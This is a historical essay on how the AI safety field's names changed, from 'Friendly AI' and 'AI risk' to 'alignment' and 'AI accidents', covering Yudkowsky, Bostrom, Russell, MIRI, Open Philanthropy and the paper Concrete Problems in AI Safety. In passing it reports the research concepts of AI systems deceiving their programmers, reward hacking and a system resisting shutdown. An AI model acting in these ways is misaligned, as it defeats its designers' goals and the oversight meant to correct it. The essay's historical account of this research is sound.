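# From "AI risk" to "AI safety": how the field's name changed

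## 2001–2015: "Friendly AI", "AI risk" and the search for a replacement

Since 2001, researchers and writers have used "Friendly AI", "AI risk", "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as names for one worry and for the work of dealing with it. The worry, which does not assume malice, is that engineers will build a machine far better than people at making plans, give it a goal that is not quite the one they meant, and then be unable to stop it. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002), a philosopher at Oxford, imagined people telling a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem. The system rebuilds the solar system as one huge calculator and kills the person who asked. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so the term also covers some futures in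 which people survive. Among the sudden disasters that he ranked by rough probability, a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living.

### "Friendly AI", a goal and a field

The name "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) in 2000. From its founding until 2006, the institute's official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

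*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document almost as long as a book, defined "Friendly AI" as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Its glossary gave the term three senses: the field of study of how to produce such actions, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. In the first sense, Yudkowsky called it an "umbrella term", a name for a whole field rather than for one problem or method within it.

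Yudkowsky used "friendly" for any AI whose outward behaviour a person would roughly call friendly. He wrote that he had not chosen the word to imply any particular internal mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. But he ruled out solutions that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because they might work for a while and would then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an advanced AI by force.

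The word "friendly" caused trouble because it already had an everyday meaning. A short companion article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), explained the term by contrast with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, which risked bringing Hollywood into the discussion. The LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence* entry warned that the capital F marked a term of art, and that a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate or fun to hang out with. Some readers got the wrong impression anyway. In a comment under *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a 2014 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader recalled finding the language "silly and anthropomorphic" and the scenarios implausible as a result. A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log (2025) also remembered that the plain meaning had confused people. These two anonymous comments, one written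 a decade later, show that the objection existed but not how common it was.

The same wiki entry also noted that people often associated "Friendly AI" with Yudkowsky's particular proposals for how such a system should behave. The best known was "coherent extrapolated volition", which Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, summarise as having an AI charitably carry out humanity's well-informed will wherever there is broad agreement. The name made it awkward for a researcher to share the worry while thinking that proposal hopeless.

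The term "friendly AI" still appeared in the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The 2009 edition cited Yudkowsky and discussed how to give AI systems utility functions (numerical scores for how desirable each outcome is) that would "remain friendly" as the systems evolved. In 2014, Russell was looking for a different term.

### "AI risk" and "AI safety"

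Meanwhile, people mostly called the danger itself "AI risk". The phrase can cover any danger from AI, but in the small community around Yudkowsky and Bostrom it usually meant catastrophe from very capable AI. Early uses mentioned the potential benefits alongside the risks. Yudkowsky titled a 2008 book chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", and in 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote for the discussion site LessWrong about "AI risk and opportunity". Later writers tended to mention only the risks, as in the research project AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*. The glossary, which cites a work from 2015, includes Bostrom's definition of existential risk and dozens of terms from his later writing, but it has no entry for "Friendly AI", "AI safety" or "alignment".

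"AI risk" works well enough as a label for a topic, but it is a poor name for a profession because it names what everyone involved hopes to prevent. "AI safety" does not have that problem, and it was already in use.

In 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, formally proposed replacing "machine ethics", the attempt to let machines make ethical decisions, with a science of safety engineering for intelligent agents. *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* argued that machine ethics was misguided, and so was the idea of giving machines rights. Yampolskiy challenged researchers to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while repeatedly improving their own design.

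In *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), published by Yampolskiy's university, the University of Louisville, the staff writer Betty Coffman stated that he "literally coined the term 'AI safety'". She offered no date or document, and the claim is doubtful in any but the narrowest sense. AI researchers had been writing about safe machines since at least 1994, when Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published "The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)", on software that would not let humans come to harm. In 2002 AAAI, the main American association for AI research, held a symposium on the subject. The contents page of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* lists papers on safe reinforcement learning, safe adaptation in cars and safe learning in "mission-critical domains".

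Yampolskiy said he was introducing the name "artificial intelligence (AI) safety engineering", but he wrote about AI safety as an existing field. He credited earlier work from 1998, 2003 and 2004, and described a "common theme in AI safety research", the idea of keeping a superintelligent system in sealed hardware, which he traced to Eric Drexler in 1986. However, none of these earlier works is known to contain the exact words "AI safety", so he may have been the first to use the phrase in print. Muehlhauser wrote that the Singularity Institute's founders had discussed an organisation "specializing in AI safety" in May 2000, but he wrote this in 2012, and the phrase is probably his rather than theirs.

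By August 2014 MIRI was using the safety vocabulary freely, but the field had not settled on a name. In an essay that month MIRI argued that "AI safety engineering" would become much harder as AI methods grew more versatile and less open to human inspection. The essay drew heavily on the language of verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification. It cited work on autonomous Air Force systems, but MIRI doubted that "AGI safety" was just an extension of such work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can pursue goals across a very wide range of situations. Such a system might, for example, model its own programmers and choose actions that made it look safer to them than it was. The essay still used "friendly AI", in lower case and quotation marks, as another name for "high-assurance AGI". Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley,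 was similarly cautious with the rival term. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, reproduces a passage in which he put "AI safety" in quotation marks when describing what most thinking on the subject had been about.

### 2014: from "Friendly AI" to "aligned"

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offered another candidate, "the control problem", his name for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from harming the people who build it. He grouped the possible solutions into two kinds. One limits what the system can do, for example by "boxing" it (reducing its contact with the outside world) or "stunting" it (restricting its abilities or information). The other shapes the system's goals, either by writing human values into it directly or by having it learn them.

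According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who has given the fullest account of what happened next, Russell and MIRI were both looking in 2014 for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" because the field was becoming a real one, and both disliked "the control problem". By early 2017 at the latest, Yudkowsky had written that "control" sounded adversarial to him, as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and the engineers had to wrestle with it. He also objected to "AI safety". He argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up, since staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge, and that pointing an AI in a good direction should likewise be part of building one. He published these reasons after the new name was chosen, and they may be tidier than what people said in 2014.

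Bensinger recalled in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a question thread on LessWrong, that Russell then suggested "alignment" to MIRI in conversation, before anyone was using it publicly as a name for the problem. He backed part of this account with dates from MIRI's drafts of its research agenda, which still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had "aligned AI" by 20 November. Even before the switch, the drafts contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

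Those four weeks overlapped with a public quarrel. On 14 November the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) complained about Musk, Hawking and others calling AI an existential threat, "whatever scary language there is". He thought this a silly way to express anxiety about technology. He also held that the idea of AI as a new kind of creature was a religious myth that hid the unpaid people whose data made the systems work, so a gentler name for the danger would not have won him over. MIRI's reply of 18 November, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), defended "the standard case for AI as an existential risk". MIRI was still saying "existential risk" in public in the same week that its researchers were changing "Friendly" to "aligned" in a technical draft, so at least at this point the new word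 was not a way of avoiding the old subject.

Russell joined the same Edge discussion later that month. He granted that many arguments for danger had been unconvincing, especially those about machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He worried instead about machines that make very good decisions in the service of a slightly wrong objective. He explained that when a system sets the values of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective does not reward keeping them moderate. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad for them. For example, a delivery robot scored only on speed may drive through flower beds.

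Russell concluded that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and he called this task "the value alignment problem". He compared it to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as an ordinary part of their subject, and so invited AI researchers to see the problem as their own. In a later essay for Edge, he extended the invitation to people with no interest in superintelligence, noting that household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share much of the human value system.

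Others still used the older term "AI risk" when describing Stuart Russell's argument. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported his essay on 8 December 2014 in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, and AI Impacts summarised it in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. People at first used "alignment" for the technical problem and kept "AI risk" as the name of the topic.

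MIRI's agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, appeared on 23 December 2014, according to MIRI's *Revisions* page. In its announcement, MIRI quoted the agenda's definition, under which a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals" is "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned". This is close to what "Friendly" had meant in 2001, without the suggestion of a personality. It is also more demanding than many later definitions. Burden et al., for instance, count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular person or institution, whether or not those values are good.

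The reader who had found "friendly" silly was commenting on this agenda, and hoped that MIRI would "continue to use clear, objective language". This comment, from one person, is the closest thing to a contemporary assessment of the change.

### Who chose the word, and why "value" fell out of it

The people involved do not agree on all of this. Bensinger wrote his longer account after talking briefly with Yudkowsky, and told readers to treat it with some skepticism. Soares skimmed it and said it did not quite match his own recollections, but did not say which parts he would change.

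Russell's role is the most disputed point. Yudkowsky credited him in writing with coining "value alignment problem", but another contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* asked Russell at a public event and reported that he denied coining the name. Russell could have recommended the phrase without inventing it, which would help reconcile the two accounts. The dates do not settle the matter. Russell's Edge essay appeared in November and MIRI used the word "alignment" in print in December, but MIRI's drafts had already changed by 20 November, within a week of the start of the Edge discussion. That left little time to borrow from the published essay and fits better with an earlier private conversation, though no record of one has been found.

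The phrase "value alignment" had already appeared in a 2002 AAAI symposium paper, Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment*. They started from what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another whose values differ and has to find incentives that make the second serve the first. Their case was harder because the principal was a human user and the agent was a piece of technology with limited perceptions and actions, so the two did not even see the problem in the same terms. They identified conditions under which the user could trust such an agent, and proved that it is always possible to create those conditions. Few researchers cited the paper. Russell may have read it, or he may have arrived at the phrase independently, which would not be surprising given how ordinary the words are.

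Bensinger gave two reasons why MIRI shortened "value alignment" to "alignment". First, MIRI did not want people to mistake the value learning problem, which is how to get a system to learn what humans want, for the whole alignment problem. Second, "value alignment" can suggest that humans and machines both have values that need to be brought into agreement, whereas people usually speak of values as something humans have. Yudkowsky in particular had reserved "values" for humanity's true preferences.

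The second reason is a matter of taste, but the agenda itself gives good support for the first. It sets out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it receives, specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Only the second challenge is about values. Of the six supporting papers MIRI listed, one was on value learning. The others covered corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it), decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, self-improving agents and models of the world. This range of work gave MIRI an obvious interest in a broader name.

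The shorter name left a disagreement in place. According to Bensinger, Russell had understood "Friendly AI" to be about giving machines good goals that defer to humans, while MIRI had understood it to be about getting good outcomes by any technical means, including boxing. Each side carried its own meaning over to "alignment", and the split fed later arguments about how narrowly to use the word. Yudkowsky's 2001 text only partly supports Bensinger's account of MIRI's view. Yudkowsky did define Friendliness by behaviour, but he also refused to rely on keeping the AI weak, which leaves less room for boxing than Bensinger's summary implies.

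### "Robust and beneficial"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, that used none of these names. Its central request was for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial" as it grows more capable. The letter also put the aim more plainly: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

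The letter's first paragraph describes progress in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles and machine translation. The second discusses money and then the potential benefits, which it calls "huge", adding that an end to disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". That paragraph's last sentence is the first to mention a downside. It recommends research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but the letter does not describe the pitfalls. The third paragraph returns to "maximizing the societal benefit of AI". In the body of the letter, "benefit" and "beneficial" occur six times in total and "pitfalls" once. The words "risk", "danger", "safety", "alignment" and "superintelligence" do not occur.

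Yet Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Soares and Fallenstein all signed the letter, along with Musk and Hawking. So did Russell and Norvig, the president of AAAI, the three founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning. Weld and Etzioni, who had issued their call to arms in 1994, also signed, and the total eventually passed 8,000. The letter gives no reason for its wording, but it was probably written to be acceptable to researchers who would have balked at "existential risk", since an AI researcher would find it hard to reject a sentence asking that AI systems do what people want. This also makes it hard to tell from a signature what the signer was afraid of, or whether they were afraid at all. Two of the graduate students who signed, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the following year,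 in which they and their co-authors had to say what could go wrong.

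## 2016: "potential risks" and "accidents"

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, also could not tell what the signatures meant. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and gives away money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell's August overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), treated the open letter as evidence. If the signers thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching, that was a reason to take it seriously. If they did not, then well-placed people had signed without examining the issue, which was also a reason to worry. On this reasoning, almost any answer favoured looking further, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy made the subject a major priority.

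### "Potential risks from advanced AI"

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy had listed the cause as "risks from artificial intelligence", next to geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. By August it had added the words "potential" and "advanced". Good Ventures (2015), Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, still used the shorter style that month, when it recorded a grant of $1,186,000 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.

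Both added words fit what Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led the work on AI, wrote the following May. He expected AI's effects to be good overall, thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, and did not think the systems of 2016 posed these risks.

He also wanted a term for the kind of AI he had in mind. On 6 May, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

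- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a change of that size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

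Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than "superintelligence", which in Bostrom's definition greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would not be superintelligent, but it might speed up science enough to be transformative. It would not need anything like human consciousness either. Karnofsky chose a broad term because such systems might bring different benefits and dangers from a superintelligence, and because his forecast, at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, depended on there being many routes to it. A broad definition makes the forecast easier to defend because more kinds of system would count. It probably also helped with readers who found superintelligence far-fetched, though he did not offer this as a reason.

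### Misuse, accidents and the rest

Karnofsky's main post that month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the dangers by how they would come about. "Misuse risks" involve deliberate harm, as when terrorists or an authoritarian government get hold of enormously powerful technology that AI has made possible. "Accident risks" involve unintended harm, which arises when a capable system pursues a goal other than the one its programmers had in mind, or fails to notice that its circumstances have changed. Karnofsky put the effects of widespread use, such as job losses and greater inequality, under "other risks". He expected these to develop gradually, do less damage in the worst case and get more attention from other people, so Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on them.

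"Accident" is a broad term here. Karnofsky's worst case was a highly intelligent system that nobody could keep in check, using powerful technologies to pursue a bad goal. The 2015 overview had discussed this under the heading "Loss of control of advanced agents", although GiveWell also described Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there as mainly about "a particular kind of accident risk". In the funder's vocabulary, the catastrophe that had worried Yudkowsky since 2001 was now an accident, which is accurate but more likely to remind a reader of factory safety than of *The Terminator*.

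Even Open Philanthropy did not settle on one vocabulary. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of the programme, kept the cause's name but divided the risks into strategic risks, about how influential actors respond to advanced AI, and misalignment risks, about whether the systems reliably do what people want.

### Reasons for careful communication

Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this area while trying to do good. Publicity about the risks could lead to crude or inaccurate media stories, and he believed it already had to some degree. Those stories could lead to premature regulation, which might slow down useful work or push research underground or abroad. Researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He also worried about the effects of his own funding, since people paid to think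 about misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as they could.

His answer was to stay in close touch with leading researchers, rely on experts for technical judgements, and keep mentioning the benefits of AI. He hoped to interest people in reducing the risks "without causing people to view AI as more threatening than positive", and he considered the blog posts part of a "communications strategy".

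Karnofsky gave all this as a reason to communicate carefully. He did not say that it explained the programme's name, so that connection is an inference, and the dates support it only modestly. The name was in use nine months before the May posts, in a document that already discussed premature regulation. But Open Philanthropy was fairly relaxed about the problem at that point, guessing in its overview that work in the field would make unwarranted regulation less likely.

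Karnofsky did have some evidence about how researchers felt. Over the previous couple of months, Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with AI and machine-learning researchers it did not know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. It held 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. A couple of the people he reached were highly sceptical, and a few prominent researchers he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the others he reached had not spent much time on the subject and seemed broadly supportive.

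This is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The people who declined may well have been the harshest critics, and anyone talking to a foundation about to make grants has a reason to be agreeable. The conversations were also confidential, so outsiders cannot check his summary. The conversations suggest that lack of interest was a bigger problem than hostility, but they do not show that anyone's reaction depended on the wording.

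That September Karnofsky described another obstacle, embarrassment, in a long personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. When he first met MIRI's ideas in 2007, many people he spoke to thought them "wacky" or "silly", and he assumed that the experts who ignored them had good counterarguments. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. His friends' colleagues seemed mostly uninterested, or reluctant to discuss such things "for fear of appearing unserious to others". By the time he published a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. If he was right about the embarrassment, a sober vocabulary could have helped. His own vocabulary had changed. In the write-up he calls "friendly" "Eliezer's term" and the technical problem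 "the value alignment problem".

### From the funder to the paper

In the 6 May post, Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most about the prospects for transformative AI. He added that they were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as it can. In June the three published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Paul Christiano, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Dan Mané, who worked at Google Brain with Amodei and Olah.

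The paper and the posts cover some of the same problems. In May Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was working with its advisers to identify the most important "concrete, known technical challenges". Three of his examples also appear in the paper: building learning systems that do not seize control of their own rewards, that avoid far-reaching side effects, and that cope with large changes in their inputs. The paper thanks Karnofsky, Dewey and their colleague Nick Beckstead for discussions, and Karnofsky added a link to it to his post on 24 June.

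None of this shows that Open Philanthropy commissioned the paper or chose its language. On technical matters, the advisers probably influenced the funder more than the funder influenced them. The word "accident" was already in the 2015 overview, which Amodei and Steinhardt had advised on, so either side could have introduced it.

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It traced accidents to three sources, derived five research problems from them, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

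One source of accidents is a wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that way is faster, which is a *negative side effect*. Russell's argument about the variables that an objective leaves out applies here. The designer can penalise broken vases but cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. Penalising every change to the room does not work either, because the robot would then try to stop other people from changing things. A better penalty compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. A wrong objective can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the robot finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose. If the reward is for not finding any mess, the robot might disable its own vision or cover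 the mess with something it cannot see through.

A designer may also know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It could get this right by asking people whether they had lost anything, but it cannot ask all the time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the problem of learning from such limited feedback *scalable oversight*, though its abstract uses "scalable supervision".

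Finally, the robot may have the right objective but learn badly. *Safe exploration* means letting it try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions the robot trained in and those it works in. Harsh cleaning materials suited to a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Machine-learning systems are often confident when they make such mistakes, so people get no warning.

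The examples are mild, but the same mechanisms underlie the older worry. A month earlier, Karnofsky had explained reward hacking with the example of a future system that sets its reward sensor to the maximum and then keeps people from shutting it down for as long as possible. The robot that disables its vision also interferes with its own sensor, but it doesn't try to prevent a shutdown.

Much of the public discussion of accidents had been about extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues explained that they left these out because they thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without them, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cited two critics of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had made this complaint. Their stated reason was about doing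 good research, and they did not mention alarm, regulation or the press. They found the risk of large accidents harder to gauge than that of small ones, but still thought it prudent to develop an approach that would keep working as systems became more powerful.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distances itself somewhat from the people who first raised the subject. Near the end, it lists Bostrom's institute and MIRI under the label "Futurist Community". It credits MIRI with studying several of the same issues, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and describes its own focus as the empirical study of practical problems in modern machine learning.

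*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treated "AI safety" as a term already in use, saying that mitigating accident risk was "often referred to as 'AI safety' in public discussions". There the term covers only the accident half of Karnofsky's pair. Misuse, which the paper calls "abuse", appears later in a list with privacy, fairness and security. But that list is headed "Related Problems in Safety", so even within the paper it is not quite clear how far "safety" extends. Schulman and Steinhardt later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which used "ML Safety" more broadly, as an umbrella term for four problems, including "alignment".

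### Two announcements of one paper

Google's announcement, Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), is milder than the paper he had just co-written and does not use the word "accident". Olah called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems", and described most earlier discussion of safety as "very hypothetical and speculative". The announcement keeps the paper's example of a robot that covers up messes, but omits the possibility that it might disable its own vision.

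A day earlier, Christiano and Greg Brockman had announced the same paper in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). They kept the word "accidents" and explained that preventing them means "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do", which closely resembles the plainest sentence in the 2015 open letter. They also asked whether a system could learn about its environment "without executing catastrophic actions". The two companies' posts are short and by different writers, so the difference in wording could easily be a matter of personal style, though Google may have been more cautious than OpenAI about how its products sounded. Both posts have "AI safety" in their titles. Christiano, who had once distanced himself from the phrase by putting it in quotation marks, now used it without them.

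### A "human-compatible" center

On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2016) called the cause "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", the field it hoped to establish "AI safety", and one of the topics the center might study "value alignment". Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would secure the work a place in mainstream AI research. It gave even odds that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

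The center used "human-compatible" instead of any of these names. The term describes the AI that the center's founders want without mentioning the danger, much as "Friendly" had done.

Others described the center in their usual terms. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute about "value alignment" and "AI safety research". *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for people who follow philanthropy, called the cause "artificial intelligence risk". At the launch, Russell again dismissed the idea of sentient, evil robots. But Carmichael's article in the magazine Inverse, *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, began by counting Berkeley among the institutions trying to stop "malevolent artificial intelligence from destroying humanity".

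## 2016–2017: the argument over less alarming words

The press often described the worry as "malevolent artificial intelligence", and some leading AI researchers dismissed the subject on that basis. The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Early in 2015, in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. Fortune (2016) quoted him making the comparison again at a conference that March. He said he did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to be on one. A year later, according to Stanford's business school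 (Stanford GSB, 2017), he complained that hype about evil AI hid the more serious issue of job losses.

Ng objected partly to the idea that machines would become sentient or evil. Russell rejected that idea too, so a better name might have cleared up the misunderstanding. But Ng also doubted that anyone could do useful work on the problem so early, and a new name could not have resolved that doubt.

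The White House held four public symposia on AI in 2016. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reported that many speakers, especially at the first, wanted to concentrate on short-term concerns. Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call to arms on safe software and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, opened the series by arguing that there was ample time to deal with artificial general intelligence later. For now he preferred to discuss jobs and privacy. When an audience member questioned him, though, he predicted that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it grew more complex, which is close to what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* meant by an accident. Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute and so had reason to look for common ground, later said that across all four events, speakers insisted on short-term issues and then described research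 on control, transparency and bias. The government's report that October, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had reacted badly to the focus on superintelligence, some because they saw it as a distraction from present harms such as racial bias (Baum 2016). In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) added that researchers regarded claims about distant AI as untestable and feared for their reputations in a field that had already been through several cycles of hype and disappointment. He quoted the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who had written in 2010 that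 researchers worried they would "risk losing our respectability". If that fear was keeping researchers away, a more sober name might attract some of them.

### Amodei on why the paper went down well

In August 2016 Baum interviewed Dario Amodei about how people had received *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The transcript appeared as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). Amodei, who had worked at Baidu and then Google before joining OpenAI, said the reaction had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. He recalled headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns" and contrasted them with alarmist stories about "Terminator robots".

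Amodei was also pleased that Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries, had praised the paper. Etzioni had told MIT Technology Review in June, "It's the right people asking the right questions", but added that time would tell about the answers, which Amodei did not repeat. Etzioni had complained that earlier discussions were too vague for scientists and engineers to engage with, and he thought the paper's scenarios were specific enough for real research.

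Amodei gave a similar reason for writing it that way. He had seen speech recognisers do very well on clean recordings of American speakers and terribly on accented or noisy speech, and he knew that Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, and believed that problems like reward hacking, in a system more powerful than people, could lead to the scenarios Bostrom described. But he wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher guesses that a system has some problem, tests for it, finds the guess partly right, and tries again. He called his disagreement with "the AI safety community" tactical. He meant the people around Bostrom, so he still used "AI safety" for the older group even though he was the lead author of a paper that tied the phrase to accidents.

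This is one author's account of his own paper, given to a friendly interviewer two months after publication. Amodei said he had never met anyone who opposed all work on such problems. Baum suggested that indifference might be the larger obstacle. He recalled that when he raised social issues with fellow engineers, they listened and then more or less told him to get back to work.

The effect of the name is hard to separate from everything else that changed with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper used calmer words, but it also gave household examples, proposed experiments and carried Google's name. The label "AI safety" was already in use before the paper appeared. Etzioni's stated reason was about content, and his phrase "the right people" suggests that it mattered who was asking.

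Etzioni had approved of the paper in June but did not share the larger worry behind it, which also suggests that the content mattered more. In September he published an article arguing that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat, based on a survey in which 67.5% of respondents put it more than 25 years away. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey included no question about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not change his mind about the risk.

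### Baum on what moves researchers

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) also gave a more general account of how to persuade AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. He distinguished *extrinsic measures*, which constrain researchers or offer them incentives from outside, from *intrinsic measures*, which make them want to choose beneficial designs. He thought most earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and neglected how people react to being told what to do. For example, laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly succeed with little enforcement, but a constitutional ban on flag burning might lead to more burnt flags, because burning one would become a protest against the ban.

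Choosing a name is one of the intrinsic measures. Baum recommended framing messages so that beneficial AI sounds appealing, but also building social norms, finding messengers whom researchers respect, and stigmatizing AI that is not beneficial. Stigma is hard to reconcile with the case for gentle words because it works by making people uncomfortable. Baum had little research on AI to draw on, so he took his examples from other subjects, such as environmental protection. He gave good reasons to expect framing to matter but did not measure how much it matters to AI researchers, and he called for studies of their social psychology.

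### "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk"

The most detailed proposal for a change of wording came a year later, in Lee Sharkey's Effective Altruism Forum post *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017). Sharkey cited Baum on framing and argued that people concerned about AI should talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". He took his definition of an accident from Amodei's paper. He kept "AI safety" for the work and did not want to rename the field.

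He did not claim to have invented the term either. In 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had warned that leaving a servant to choose how to carry out our wishes exposes us to "accidents and incidents". In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price reported that Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, thought in his gloomier moods that an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease.

Sharkey's complaint was that people used "AI risk" in three senses:

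- "An AI risk" is any one danger from AI, such as an accident, deliberate misuse, or mass unemployment caused by systems working as intended.
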